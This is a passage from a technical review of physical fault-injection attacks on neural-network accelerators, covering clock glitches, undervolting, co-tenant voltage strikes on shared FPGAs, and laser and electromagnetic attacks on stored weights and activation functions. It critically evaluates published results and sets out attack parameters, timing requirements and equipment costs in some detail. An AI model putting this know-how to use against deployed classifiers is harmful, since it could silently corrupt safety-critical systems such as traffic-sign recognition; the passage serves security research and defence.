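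A sequential argmax goes through the classes one at a time and stores the best score so far. Suppose the picture shows a 3, and class 3 scores 90, class 8 scores 60 and the rest score less. When the circuit reaches class 3, it should store 90 as the new best score. If a glitch makes it miss that update, it later stores 60 for class 8 and reports an 8, even though all ten scores are correct. If the picture shows a 5, missing the update for class 3 does no harm, because class 3 would not have had the highest score anyway.

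Malik and colleagues needed one glitch per image and succeeded 80% to 87% of the time for the class they attacked, without causing errors in the others. They report that the model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%, but these figures almost certainly describe only the attacked class. Subtracting the two success rates from 94.7 gives exactly 14.7 and 7.7, and overall accuracy could not have fallen that far without errors in the other classes. If the ten digits are about equally common, losing 80 to 87 percentage points on one of them would lower overall accuracy by only 8 or 9 points, to between 86% and 87%.

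Overall accuracy could fall as low as 7.7% only if the attacker moved the glitch for every picture to match its correct digit, which would require knowing that digit before the network classified the picture.

Malik and colleagues call this the first successful targeted misclassification of such a network on FPGA hardware, and describe earlier attacks as random. However, Ordoñez and Yang had steered predictions into chosen groups the year before, so the claim depends on what "targeted" means. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, point out that Malik and colleagues use it to refer to the class the attacker suppresses. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning normally use the word for an attack in which the attacker chooses the model's answer for a particular input.

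If an attacker suppresses the class "stop sign", the network outputs whichever sign it ranked second, whereas forcing an answer would make it output a sign the attacker picked, such as a speed limit. Ordoñez and Yang's attack is in between, since the attacker chooses a destination, but only to within a batch. Hommes and colleagues list both experiments as not targeted, with an asterisk, in their comparison of published attacks.

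Suppressing one class can still be dangerous, because a car that fails to recognise a stop sign may drive through the junction whichever class the network assigns to the sign instead. The failure is also harder to trace than the near-total breakdown in the 2020 attack, because the network still appears to work normally on other classes.

Hommes and colleagues describe two attacks on microcontrollers, small processors that run a neural network as ordinary software. A clock glitch made the processor leave the softmax loop after the first class, so every input came out as class 0. The attacker could not choose another class. The method does not carry over directly to an FPGA accelerator that computes softmax in dedicated logic, because there is no instruction for the glitch to skip.

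### Reaching the clock from outside

In the KV260 study, the glitch circuit was part of the same FPGA design as the accelerator it attacked. The DPU sent it a signal at the start of each inference, and software on the board set the glitch's timing and length. Liu and colleagues also put their glitch module on the same FPGA as the DPU, directly in the DPU's clock line. Hommes and colleagues criticise the KV260 study and Malik's experiment for assuming that the attacker can access the hardware design and alter its internal clock.

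Ordoñez and Yang assume a less capable attacker than this, one who knows nothing about the network and reaches the accelerator through an interface or by sharing its hardware. The assumption about knowledge is consistent with the experiment, which used only the network's outputs and the timing of its runs. The assumption about access is much less justified, because a co-tenant can disturb a shared power supply but has no ordinary way to put a switch into another customer's clock line.

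Someone who supplies the FPGA design, or tampers with it before delivery, could add such a switch, but they would have easier options, such as a hidden circuit that changes the answer directly. Security researchers call a malicious addition like this a hardware Trojan. Liu and colleagues sharply distinguish Trojans from fault injection, arguing that a Trojan has to be added during development, whereas fault injection works on hardware already in use. By that standard, their own experiment partly resembles a Trojan attack, because its glitch module also had to be in the design beforehand.

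Tajik and Ganji count the 2020 attack among those available to someone with physical access to the device. But physical access gives an attacker the external clock input, and most FPGA designs don't use that clock directly. They generate their internal clocks with a phase-locked loop (PLL), an on-chip oscillator that continually adjusts to follow the external clock. The PLL tends to filter out small disturbances. A larger disturbance can make it lose lock, which a status signal then indicates to the rest of the design.

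In *Sneaky Glitch*, Leuenberger, Willi and colleagues (2024) fed a 100 MHz clock into two AMD chips and tried every glitch position and width that their generator could produce. Some glitches made the older chip, a Zynq-7000, lose its lock. Others briefly raised the frequency of the internal clock while the status signal still showed a lock. The Zynq-7000's clock reached up to 168 MHz, which shortens the period from 10 ns to about 6 ns, and returned to normal within about seven cycles. The newer Zynq UltraScale+ reached 131 MHz, a period of about 7.6 ns.

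The UltraScale+ result is relevant here because the KV260 and ZCU102 boards use chips from that family. A period of 7.6 ns instead of 10 ns is 24% shorter. In the KV260 experiment, switching the clock one way could shorten a period by up to 25%, while switching it the other way could shorten one by up to 75%. If the errors came mostly from the switch with the larger reduction, a glitch that had passed through the PLL might be too weak to cause them, depending on the accelerator's timing margin.

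A glitch from outside would also be less selective. The three attacks succeeded partly because of where the fault landed. Liu's group, like Ordoñez and Yang, disturbed only the clock of the DSP blocks, so the control logic kept working. A PLL that speeds up also speeds up every circuit it clocks. In a DPU, this could include the logic that fetches instructions and addresses memory, so the attacker might get a crash instead of a wrong label.

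Seven cycles at 100 MHz last less than 70 ns, short enough to stay within one batch of classes, but the attacker has to know when the last layer is running. In the KV260 experiment, the DPU signaled the start of each run. Ordoñez and Yang suggest that a real attacker could detect the start from the chip's power consumption, but they did not test this. To hit a chosen batch in ResNet50, the glitch would have to come within about 0.6 µs of the right moment after a wait of roughly 8.5 ms, an accuracy of about one part in 14,000. The high success rates indicate that the DPU's schedule is steady enough for this, at least on a laboratory board with a clean start signal.

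These experiments show what would follow if the right signals arrived late at the right moment, but not that an outsider could open a finished product, take over its clock and steer the network's answers. Leuenberger and colleagues ran no neural network on their chips, and none of the three attacks on neural networks went through the external clock input. Ordoñez and Yang expect any method that delays signals to work in place of a clock glitch. They did not try a drop in supply voltage, which would delay signals without access to the clock.

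## Experiments with supply voltage, including circuits that share an FPGA

A drop in supply voltage makes signals arrive late even if the clock is unchanged. Researchers have caused such drops with pulse generators wired to the board, commands to the board's voltage regulator, and power-hungry circuits on the same FPGA as the victim. Results varied among the attacks that shared an FPGA with the victim. One lowered a small network's accuracy by 14 percentage points, another made a large network misclassify every picture of an ostrich, and a third did not lower accuracy.

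### Pulses on the supply line

In 2013, Zussa and colleagues used voltage glitches that mostly caused the same faults as clock glitches but took far more work to produce. They had to modify the board so that their pulses reached the FPGA's 1.2 V core supply, and remove a capacitor that would have absorbed the pulses. Even then, a pulse of about 20 ns needed an amplitude of more than 30 V, because the wiring into the chip filtered out most of it.

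The pulse that worked also changed with the data. To save time, the researchers fixed the pulse and varied the steady supply voltage instead. The work was still slow, and they reported voltage faults for only 140 rounds of the cipher, compared with clock faults for ten rounds on each of 1,000 sets of data.

The attack could not fault some rounds of the cipher, because a voltage pulse spreads over neighbouring clock cycles. If a fast round sits between two slow ones, one of the slow ones fails first. This spread would matter less in an attack on a neural network. Each cipher round lasted 10 ns, whereas ResNet50's last layer takes about 37 µs on a DPU, so a pulse that spreads over 30 ns can fall within one layer.

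The team had to infer the voltage inside the chip from measurements outside it. In a follow-up, *Analysis of the fault injection mechanism* (2014), Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues used an on-chip voltmeter to study downward and upward voltage pulses.

### Undervolting a whole accelerator

On some boards, anyone who can send commands to the voltage regulator can lower the supply voltage without rewiring anything. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (Salami, Onural and colleagues, 2020) reports doing this on three ZCU102 boards to see how much power it could save. The boards ran five image classifiers on DPUs. The researchers lowered the voltage of the supply that feeds the lookup tables, DSP blocks and wiring. That supply accounted for more than 99.9% of the chip's power. Block RAM has a separate supply on this board.

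| Supply voltage (average) | Effect on the accelerator |
|---|---|
| 850 mV (rated) down to 570 mV | No loss of accuracy |
| 570 mV down to 540 mV | Accuracy falls, reaching random guessing near the bottom |
| Below 540 mV | The chip stops responding |

The accelerator could therefore run correctly at about two thirds of its rated voltage, at least in the laboratory. The range in which it kept running but gave wrong answers was only 30 mV wide. The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV between the three boards of the same model, so an attacker could not simply copy a setting that causes errors on one board and expect it to work on another.

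At 540 mV, slowing the clock from the usual 333 MHz to 200 MHz removed the errors, and the accelerator kept its full accuracy. This is good evidence that the errors were timing faults, since extra time would not restore a bit that a memory cell had lost.

The same measurements show how steeply delay rises at very low voltage. At 570 mV the circuit worked at 333 MHz, but at 540 mV even 225 MHz was too fast. Cutting the voltage by about 5% therefore increased the delay of the critical signals by roughly half or more. Under the simple rule that delay is inversely proportional to voltage, the increase would have been less than 6%. The results are averages over three boards and the frequency steps were coarse, but the gap is far too large to be explained by these limitations.

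Accuracy in the error-prone voltage range improved when the researchers let the chip warm up from 34 to 52°C. At very low voltage, transistors made with this process switch faster when warm, so better cooling can cause more timing faults.

Salami and colleagues report that ResNet and Inception were more vulnerable than the other networks, and attribute this to their larger number of parameters. This is doubtful because, by their own figures, AlexNet was more than twice the size of either, at 233 MB, yet they do not name it among the vulnerable networks. The number of classes is a likelier explanation. ResNet and Inception chose between 1,000 classes, while the other three networks had two or ten. With 1,000 classes, the gap between the top two scores tends to be smaller, so a smaller error can change the answer.

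Compressing a network also made it slightly more fragile. In tests on VGGNet, errors did more damage when the network's numbers had fewer than 8 bits. Pruning, which removes connections that contribute little, raised the system's crash voltage from 540 to 555 mV.

Operators have a strong reason to undervolt, because at 570 mV the accelerators did 2.6 times as much computation per watt as at the rated voltage, with no loss of accuracy. But the spare voltage also protects against sudden drops, so an accelerator that already runs at its lowest safe voltage has almost no margin left if a neighbouring circuit draws a surge of current.

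### Undervolting the memory that holds the weights

Researchers can also undervolt block RAM alone, which corrupts stored weights while the arithmetic runs at its normal voltage. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) describes such tests on four older AMD boards. *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (2019) reports that on the VC707, one of these board models, a network that recognised handwritten digits got 6.15% of images wrong at the crash voltage, compared with 2.56% at the normal voltage.

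This loss is much smaller than the collapse on the ZCU102, even though both experiments lowered the supply to the crash voltage. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, and the kind of fault probably matters too. On an earlier test board, only about one block RAM bit in 1,600 was wrong at the crash voltage, whereas signals that arrive late in the logic can corrupt repeated calculations in every DSP block.

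Givaki and colleagues (2020) report a higher fault rate in *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs*. Ordoñez and Yang summarise the result as a 30% fault rate in memory with an accuracy loss of only 4.92%. The 30% is presumably the share of memory locations or trials with at least one fault, or something similar, rather than the share of bits that flipped, but Ordoñez and Yang do not specify. If bits flipped independently at that rate, only about 6% of 8-bit weights would survive intact (0.7⁸), and no ordinary network would lose so little accuracy. The result therefore does not prove that networks tolerate 30% damage to their weights.

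Ordoñez and Yang attribute the small loss to the random positions of the faults. An attacker who lowers the voltage of a whole memory cannot choose which weights to damage, and most weights matter little on their own. Co-tenant attacks can be more selective because they last only nanoseconds.

### Strikes timed to one layer

In DeepStrike, Luo and colleagues put an attacker's circuit and a victim's accelerator on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. The accelerator ran LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, with its values stored in 8 bits. It normally classified 96.17% of the test images correctly. The attacker's circuit took up 15% of the chip's logic slices and was an array of self-oscillating elements that drew a surge of current when they switched on together.

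The attacker did not know the network's design and could not see its inputs or outputs. Luo and colleagues timed the attack with an on-chip sensor whose signals slow down when the voltage falls. A convolutional layer, which slides small sets of weights across the image, disturbs the supply voltage more than a pooling layer does, and the voltage steadies between layers. The attacker can therefore tell from the sensor readings when each layer begins.

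Each strike lasted 10 ns. The most damaging attack used 4,500 strikes on the second convolutional layer and lowered LeNet-5's accuracy by 14 percentage points, to about 82%. Strikes at random moments did much less harm. The timed attack was still weak compared with the clock glitches on the KV260 board, where a single 4 ns glitch cut ResNet50's accuracy to 10%. The 4,500 strikes lasted 45 µs in total, more than 11,000 times as long as that glitch. The comparison is rough because LeNet-5 has an easier task than ResNet50, but it shows how much less precise the voltage attack was.

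### Why a convolutional layer suffered most

The clock-glitch experiments found the final layer most sensitive, while DeepStrike did the most damage in a convolutional layer. These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because Ordoñez and Yang moved one short glitch through the whole run, so each moment received the same disturbance, whereas Luo and colleagues fired as many strikes as would fit into each layer. Their second convolutional layer was larger than the first and ran for longer, so it could receive more strikes.

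Luo and colleagues discuss two layers of LeNet-5 in detail, comparing the second convolutional layer with the first of the two fully connected layers. They discuss no result for the last fully connected layer, which produces the ten class scores, so their experiment does not contradict the finding that errors in the class scores do the most harm.

Running time only partly explains the loss of accuracy. The first fully connected layer ran the longest, but the same number of strikes reduced accuracy less there than in the second convolutional layer. To find out why, Luo and colleagues tested DSP blocks separately with 10,000 random inputs. At the highest attack strength, nearly every calculation was wrong. Some blocks repeated the correct result of the previous calculation because the new one was not ready, while others produced numbers with no obvious pattern.

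A repeated result often does little harm in a long sum. Suppose a layer should add the products 5, 7 and 2 to get 14. If the second product arrives late and the circuit adds the first one again, the total is 12. The error is only the difference between the two products, and it matters even less in a sum of hundreds of products. A random wrong value could cause a much larger error. Luo and colleagues suggest that fully connected layers tolerate repeated results for this reason, while convolutional layers involve more multiplications and may suffer more random faults. This is plausible, but they measured the two kinds of fault in isolated DSP blocks rather than in the layers.

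LeNet-5 also had fewer operations that could remove an error than the networks on the KV260. It used the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, which compresses large values but does not set negative ones to zero, and it had only one pooling layer. In ResNet50, an early error has to persist through many more layers before it can affect the answer.

### Corrupting weights on their way to the chip

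In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) attacked the transfer of weights from external memory to the chip, which the accelerator repeats for each image. The weights arrive in packets, one per clock cycle. If a voltage drop delays a packet, the receiving circuit can capture it twice and miss the next one. For instance, the buffer might receive packets A, B, B and D instead of A, B, C and D.

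The accelerator then does the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong weights. The copy in external memory is still intact, so the next image gets the correct weights unless the attacker repeats the attack. Checking that copy or the weight file would therefore not reveal the fault.

Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on a ZCU104 board, where the attacker's circuits used 13% of the chip's resources. In a separate test, simple self-oscillating circuits corrupted a transfer in about 85% of attempts, and a version that could pass the design software's checks did so in about 59%.

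They used an evolutionary search to decide which packets to attack. The search tries various positions, keeps those that increase the network's error and combines them into new candidates. In what they call the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the weights but can submit images, read the network's output and tell when the weights are being transferred. This is considerably more access than DeepStrike assumed.

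With 26 chosen strikes per image, ResNet-50 misclassified every ostrich in the test. Its overall accuracy also fell from 73% to 47%, which an operator who regularly checked accuracy would notice. As in the *Precision Strike* experiment with clock glitches, the attacker chose which class the network would misclassify but not which wrong label it would assign.

The researchers also attacked YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in pictures. Twenty strikes reduced its precision score for people from 0.60 to 0.05.

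ResNet-50 took 588 ms per image on this board, and the search tried at least 100 candidates for each of the 26 strikes. The search would therefore take about 25 minutes with one test image per candidate, and more than ten hours with 25 images. The victim would have to keep running the same network and loading its weights in the same order during the whole search.

Almost all of the damage came from choosing which packets to strike. On a smaller image task, 100 randomly placed strikes lowered the accuracy of VGG-11 only from 90.23% to 90.04%, while 77 chosen ones reduced it to 10.94%, close to chance for ten classes. MobileNetV2 was far more fragile, and one well-chosen strike reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 70.79% to 0.19%. For that result, the attacker knew all the weights and could search on a software copy, whereas the ResNet-50 and YOLOv2 results above were measured on the board.

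### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

Boutros and colleagues tried to disturb an accelerator on a much larger chip, an Intel Stratix 10. They first confirmed that their attack circuits could cause timing faults in a neighbouring circuit. The victims were long chains of logic that recorded late signals and ran at clock speeds the design software rated as safe. Some of these chains failed during the attack, even though attacker and victim occupied separate regions of the chip. With this separation, an attacker using self-oscillating circuits had to switch on about 75% of them to cause faults, compared with 50% when the two designs were intermingled.

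The whole board crashed when the researchers switched on more than 87.5% of the oscillating circuits, which took up about 38% of the FPGA, so an attacker who wants wrong answers has to stay below that level.

They then replaced the chains with an accelerator that ran MobileNet-V1 on ImageNet with 16-bit numbers. At its rated 540 MHz, accuracy stayed at 71.7% over 50,000 images, even during the strongest attack. The clock could run 27% to 31% faster before accuracy fell without an attack, and 18% faster during the strongest one.

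On the chains, the design software had added a margin averaging 13% of the longest path delay and ranging from 5% to 21%. Boutros and colleagues attribute the accelerator's larger tolerance to the network still being able to classify images correctly when some of the arithmetic is wrong. In some tests above the rated clock speed, the network's outputs changed noticeably but its overall accuracy stayed the same.

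Stable accuracy is not quite enough to show that a model's integrity is intact. If an attack makes the model misclassify ten images and happens to correct ten others, accuracy does not change. Boutros and colleagues compared the outputs directly, using the angle between the faulty and fault-free lists of class scores, but they averaged this angle over all images, which can hide a few badly damaged outputs.

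### Why the results differ

| | PYNQ-Z1 | ZCU104 | Stratix 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5, 8-bit, ten digits | ResNet-50, 8-bit, 1,000 classes | MobileNet-V1, 16-bit, 1,000 classes |
| Attacker's circuits | 15% of logic | 13% of resources | A third or more of the logic |
| Timing of strikes | Aimed at one layer | Aimed at chosen weight packets | Repeated throughout, not aimed |
| Part attacked | Arithmetic in one layer | Weights in transit | The whole accelerator |
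| Accuracy | 96% to about 82% | 73% to 47% | Unchanged |

The size of the attack does not explain the pattern, since the Stratix 10 attacker did the least harm even though it had the largest chip and took up the largest share of its chip.

Whether the strikes were targeted explains much more of the difference in results. Boutros and colleagues switched their circuits on and off at regular intervals, regardless of what the accelerator was doing. Untargeted strikes also did little in the other two experiments. The clearest example is VGG-11, where 100 random strikes had little effect but the same method did severe damage once the attacker chose which packets to strike.

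The Stratix 10 accelerator also kept the entire network in on-chip memory, so it had no weight transfers for an attack like Deep-Dup to target, as Boutros and colleagues point out. The accelerator's layers ran as a pipeline, each in its own hardware. It finished 1,652 images per second but needed 1.99 ms for each one, so about three images were passing through at any time. An attacker therefore could not wait until only the last layer was running, as is possible on a DPU. A strike at any moment could reach the last layer, but it would also disturb the others.

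The choice of network is a weaker explanation. MobileNetV2 collapsed after one corrupted packet, so MobileNet is not especially robust. Versions 1 and 2 differ, as do 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but these results give no reason to think that MobileNet-V1 would have survived losing its most important weights.

Timing margin and the board's power supply probably matter a great deal, but only Boutros and colleagues measured the margin. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the design software found no timing violation in their DSP test, but this doesn't show how close the chip was to failing. They note that a busy victim circuit draws current that lowers the shared voltage, so the attacker has to cause less of the drop. A fair comparison would run the same accelerator on all three boards and slowly raise the clock speed until each one failed.

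The Stratix 10 result is encouraging for accelerators with ample margin and on-chip weights. However, nobody tried carefully aimed strikes on that accelerator, so the result does not show whether it would withstand them. DeepStrike and Deep-Dup show that aimed strikes can work, but both used development boards whose margin is unknown.

### A neural network as the attacker

In PWNN ("power-wasting neural network"), Xu and colleagues caused the voltage drop with a neural network whose weights were all +1 or −1. It drew moderate power on ordinary inputs, but specially prepared inputs made a very large number of its gates switch at once. The circuit looks like an ordinary accelerator, so design checks that search for oscillators do not flag it.

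The victim circuits were an adder and an AES encryption core. The adder mainly served to measure the voltage. It passed a carry through 256 bit positions, and as the voltage fell, the carry travelled less far before the clock edge. Xu and colleagues told the design software to ignore timing violations in the adder, so its errors do not show how circuits with a normal timing margin would behave.

The cipher is the more realistic target. On a PYNQ-Z2, one attacking network corrupted 19.5% of encryptions. On the larger ZCU104, one network corrupted 2.8% on average, with a range of 0.008% to 9.7% depending on its position. Xu and colleagues describe the ZCU104's power supply as stronger, which supports the idea that the board explains part of the disagreement between the attacks on neural networks. However, the cipher also ran at different clock speeds on the two boards.

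Running more attacking networks caused more faults but gave the attacker less control over them. With eight networks, 99.5% of encryptions on the ZCU104 were wrong, but only 1.1% had the small, well-placed error that helps an attacker recover the secret key. With five in the best arrangement, 13.9% had such an error, and the researchers could collect enough of these errors in about 0.6 seconds.

An attacker who wants to steer a neural network would face a similar trade-off, but the experiment did not attack a neural network. Its fault rates do not carry over to one, because a cipher is designed so that one wrong bit changes much of the output, whereas a classifier can absorb many errors and still choose the right class. On one chip, Boutros and colleagues found that attacks that broke their test chains left the accelerator's accuracy unchanged.

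Boutros and colleagues also warn that an ordinary design could accidentally disturb itself or its neighbours. Many designs save power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, and restarting a large part at once causes a surge of current. Boutros and colleagues used this power-saving feature in two of their attack circuits.

### Do cloud customers share FPGAs?

Co-tenant attacks threaten cloud customers only if providers let several of them share an FPGA at the same time. Xu and colleagues mention that an attack could in theory also pass between chips that share a power supply on one board, but they did not test this.

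The papers disagree about whether cloud companies let several customers share an FPGA at the same time. Boutros and colleagues write that Amazon's F1 service rents FPGAs to one customer at a time, and that Microsoft's Catapult project uses them for the company's own workloads. Rakin and colleagues also write that cloud businesses did not yet support simultaneous sharing, and present it as a future possibility. Xu and colleagues, writing in 2026, name Amazon's newer F2 service and Microsoft Azure as examples of a shared hardware environment, and include F2 in what they call a well-documented setting with several tenants.

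That wording does not show that Amazon puts two customers' circuits on one F2 chip, since a "shared" service can simply mean that many customers rent from the same pool of machines. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on development boards, not on F2. It is therefore unclear whether any major provider let customers share a chip simultaneously in 2026. If none did, the danger to cloud customers was hypothetical, but it would become real if a provider began allowing this to make fuller use of its chips.

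The threat extends beyond the cloud. Xu and colleagues also consider single devices in which separate programs each control part of an FPGA. A company that combines its own accelerator with a circuit from an outside vendor could face the same problem, because both would draw on the same power supply.

Reported real-world attacks give little support for the cloud scenario so far. In their 2025 survey of fault injection, Liu and colleagues list a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and the Nintendo Switch games console as real-life examples of clock or voltage glitching. An attacker can hold and open all three devices. The list includes no attack on a shared FPGA, but it is a short selection and cannot rule one out. All the co-tenant experiments above ran on boards that the researchers controlled, and Luo and colleagues left commercial cloud FPGAs for future work.

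## Experiments with lasers and electromagnetic pulses

A voltage drop disturbs every circuit on the same supply, whereas a laser or an electromagnetic pulse acts mostly on one area of the chip. An attacker with precise enough aim might corrupt only one chosen weight. Very little of the evidence for such precise attacks comes from neural networks on FPGAs. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, of which seven used a laser, all on microcontrollers. Four targeted FPGAs, three with clock glitches and one with electromagnetic pulses.

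### One network under neutrons, a laser and emulated faults

The main laser experiment on an FPGA neural network was a reliability study, so it is not in that list. In *Comparative Analysis of Inference Errors in a Neural Network* (2018), Benevenuti, Libano and colleagues loaded a classifier onto an AMD FPGA made in a 28 nm process. (The figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller figures mean smaller memory cells.) They caused errors with a neutron beam, a laser, and emulation, which changes stored bits through the chip's configuration circuitry.

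The neutron beam covered the whole design, including parts that nobody would have thought to test separately. This made the test realistic, but one cannot tell from a wrong answer where the neutron struck. The laser could test individual modules, or even individual devices within them. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) mention in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that the FPGA design kept each layer of the network in its own area so the researchers could test the layers one by one.

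An attacker could not count on such a layout. On a DPU, the layers take turns on the same hardware, so the laser's position would determine which multiplier or buffer it hit, and only its timing would determine which layer was affected.

Benevenuti and colleagues propose checking the three methods against one another. In Benevenuti's doctoral thesis, *Enhancements on fault injection for xilinx 7 series and ultrascale+ SRAM-based FPGAs* (2022), emulation matched radiation tests better when it flipped clusters of bits and let the faults accumulate than when it flipped one configuration bit at a time. The clusters imitate the effect of a single particle upsetting several neighbouring cells.

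### How many memory cells fit under the spot

Papers about flipping chosen weight bits tend to cite old laser experiments. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) cites a 2015 study in which Selmke and colleagues aimed a laser at SRAM cells made in 90 nm and 45 nm processes. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites both that study and *How to flip a bit?*, which Agoyan and colleagues published in 2010. Memory cells have shrunk a great deal since then, and the ZCU102 and KV260 boards in the clock-glitch experiments carry 16 nm chips.

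Laser spots have not shrunk along with SRAM cells. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength, and light that can pass through silicon from the back of the chip has a wavelength of about 1 µm. The smallest spot on Dumont and colleagues' equipment was 1.5 µm wide. The table shows the area of a spot divided by the approximate area of a dense SRAM cell in each generation.

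| Process | Area of a dense SRAM cell | Cells under a 1 µm spot | Cells under a 1.5 µm spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | about 1 µm² | 1 | 2 |
| 45 nm | about 0.35 µm² | 2 | 5 |
| 28 nm | about 0.13 µm² | 6 | 14 |
| 16 nm | about 0.07 µm² | 11 | 25 |

These numbers are only a rough guide to how many bits would flip. The cells that hold an FPGA's configuration may be larger than the densest cells a process allows. A laser spot is also brightest in the middle, so at low energy perhaps only the central cell would collect enough charge to flip. But charge spreads sideways through the silicon and can reach cells outside the spot. Single-bit flips may well be possible on a 16 nm FPGA, but experiments on 90 nm and 45 nm cells don't show this.

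The loss of precision matters most to an attacker who wants a subtle effect. In block RAM, a shot that flips ten neighbouring cells could damage several weights when the attacker meant to change only one. In configuration memory, it could alter several switches or lookup-table entries at once, which is more likely to break the accelerator in an obvious way. Flip-flops are larger than memory cells and easier to hit individually, but they usually load a new value at the next clock edge, overwriting the flipped bit.

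### Changing weights as a microcontroller reads them

The microcontroller experiments show much more clearly what well-aimed faults do to a network. In 2021, Dumont and colleagues fired a laser at the flash memory of a 90 nm microcontroller while the processor was reading from it. Flash memory distinguishes 0 from 1 by comparing a cell's current with a reference current. The laser adds current, so a stored 0 reads as a 1. They could not make a 1 read as a 0, and the stored data did not change.

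Moving the laser along one axis was enough to select any of the 32 bits in a word, even though the spot was 15 µm wide, ten times the minimum. This was possible because neighbouring bit positions in the memory were about 41 µm apart (bit 17 was 700 µm from bit 0). In SRAM, where neighbouring cells can be less than 1 µm apart, the same spot would cover more than a hundred cells. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about single-bit precision in an FPGA's block RAM or configuration memory.

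Two years later, the team used the method on working networks. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023), Dumont, Hector and colleagues attacked a small network that had 620 weights of 8 bits each and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Setting a weight's sign bit to 1 turns 64 into −64 but leaves negative weights unchanged, because their sign bit is already 1.

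The researchers first fired the laser at every weight as the processor loaded it, always at the same bit position. At the most damaging position, the laser changed 25 bits and lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points. They then calculated which weights mattered most and fired only when the processor loaded those. Changing five bits, or 0.1% of the total, reduced accuracy to 39%, and changing ten reduced it to 25%. Further shots did not lower accuracy any more. A simulation had predicted nearly the same results, which suggests that researchers can use simulations to find a network's weak points before testing with a laser.

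Dumont and colleagues present the work as a security evaluation that assumes a worst-case attacker. The conditions were very favourable to the attack, because the researchers knew every weight and the program signalled them just before each one loaded. One laser spot could reach only a quarter of the weights during a run, because each 32-bit word held four of them side by side. The laser did not change the stored values, so it had to fire again for every image.

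### Skipping instructions in activation functions

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) used a laser to make an 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino hobby board skip single instructions in the activation functions.

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input is positive, the program copies it to the output and then jumps over the instruction that would set the output to zero. If the processor skips the jump, it executes that instruction, and the neuron outputs zero whatever its input.

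The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The laser made the processor skip the negation and compute 1/(1 + e^x) instead. This equals one minus the correct output, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The same fault in the hyperbolic tangent reverses the sign of the output. Attacks on softmax produced either no output or invalid values.

These faults are predictable, but changing a trained network's answer took many of them. Breier and colleagues simulated their effect on a digit classifier. To cause errors more than half the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if they used sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. For the largest layer they tried, with 80 neurons, that means 40 or 60 well-timed shots per image. ReLU probably requires more faults because many of its outputs are already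 zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing.

Skipping an instruction that controls a loop can do more damage. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used a laser and electromagnetic pulses on a 32-bit microcontroller. According to Hommes and colleagues, a single electromagnetic pulse could make the processor leave a convolution loop early, so that part of the layer never ran.

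### Which results carry over to an FPGA

A wrong weight affects a network the same way on any chip, so changing an 8-bit weight from 64 to −64 has the same effect in a DPU as in a microcontroller. Larger networks are vulnerable too. Dumont and colleagues describe a simulation in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%.

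How a fault gets into a weight depends on the chip. In a DPU's block RAM, a laser can flip a bit in either direction, and the error lasts only until the next part of the network is loaded. The flash results could apply to an FPGA board that keeps its weight file in a similar flash chip, though none of these experiments tested this. A bit misread while the system copies the file at start-up would corrupt the working copy, but the stored file would still pass a check.

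Instruction skips do not apply directly to dedicated circuits, such as the one a DPU uses for ReLU, and neither do the clock glitches that cut short a microcontroller's softmax loop. A flipped configuration bit could still force a neuron's output to zero. The ordinary processor next to the DPU executes instructions, so a skip there could also corrupt the network's output. The DPU has its own instructions, but each covers far more work than a microcontroller's, and losing one would probably leave a large block of results missing or out of date.

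Clock speed also matters. The flash experiments used 200 ns laser pulses, which last less than two clock cycles on a microcontroller running at 8 MHz but 130 cycles on DSP blocks running at 650 MHz. To corrupt one particular multiplication in an accelerator, an attacker would need a much shorter pulse and much more precise timing. Timing matters less for a flip in configuration memory, because the bit stays flipped.

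### Opening the chip and finding the target

Dumont's team milled away the microcontroller's package to expose the chip. In the 2021 experiment, leftover plastic still blocked the laser at some positions. Exposing the chip may be easier on many larger FPGAs, because manufacturers mount them face down, with the back of the silicon directly under a lid or heat sink. But an accelerator running at full speed needs cooling, and the heat sink would block the laser.

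Breier and Hou price laser equipment inconsistently, at less than $50,000 for a ready-made system in one passage and about $100,000 for a working set-up in another. They also mention a home-built system that cost less than $500, and an early experiment that used a camera flash and a microscope to change a single SRAM bit in a microcontroller. Benevenuti and Kastensmidt (2023) group lasers with particle accelerators as methods that need expensive facilities. For a recent FPGA, their description is probably more accurate than the $500 figure, because the small cells require a tightly focused beam and precise positioning.

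The attacker also has to find where on the chip to aim the laser. On the Arduino's 3 by 3 mm chip, the laser had an effect only in an area of about 50 by 70 µm, roughly 1/2,600 of the chip's area. Dumont's team mapped the flash memory in 2021 by scanning about 1,700 positions. Scanning a 10 by 10 mm FPGA in steps of 1 µm would require 100 million positions.

An attacker could map the memory cells on a second FPGA of the same model by loading known data, firing the laser and reading back which bits changed. This would show where each cell is, but not what the victim's design stores there. The contents depend on where the design software placed the buffers and, on a DPU, on which part of the network the buffers hold at that moment. Even for microcontrollers, Dumont and colleagues say the main difficulty is working out how the memory is organised, not the size of the network.

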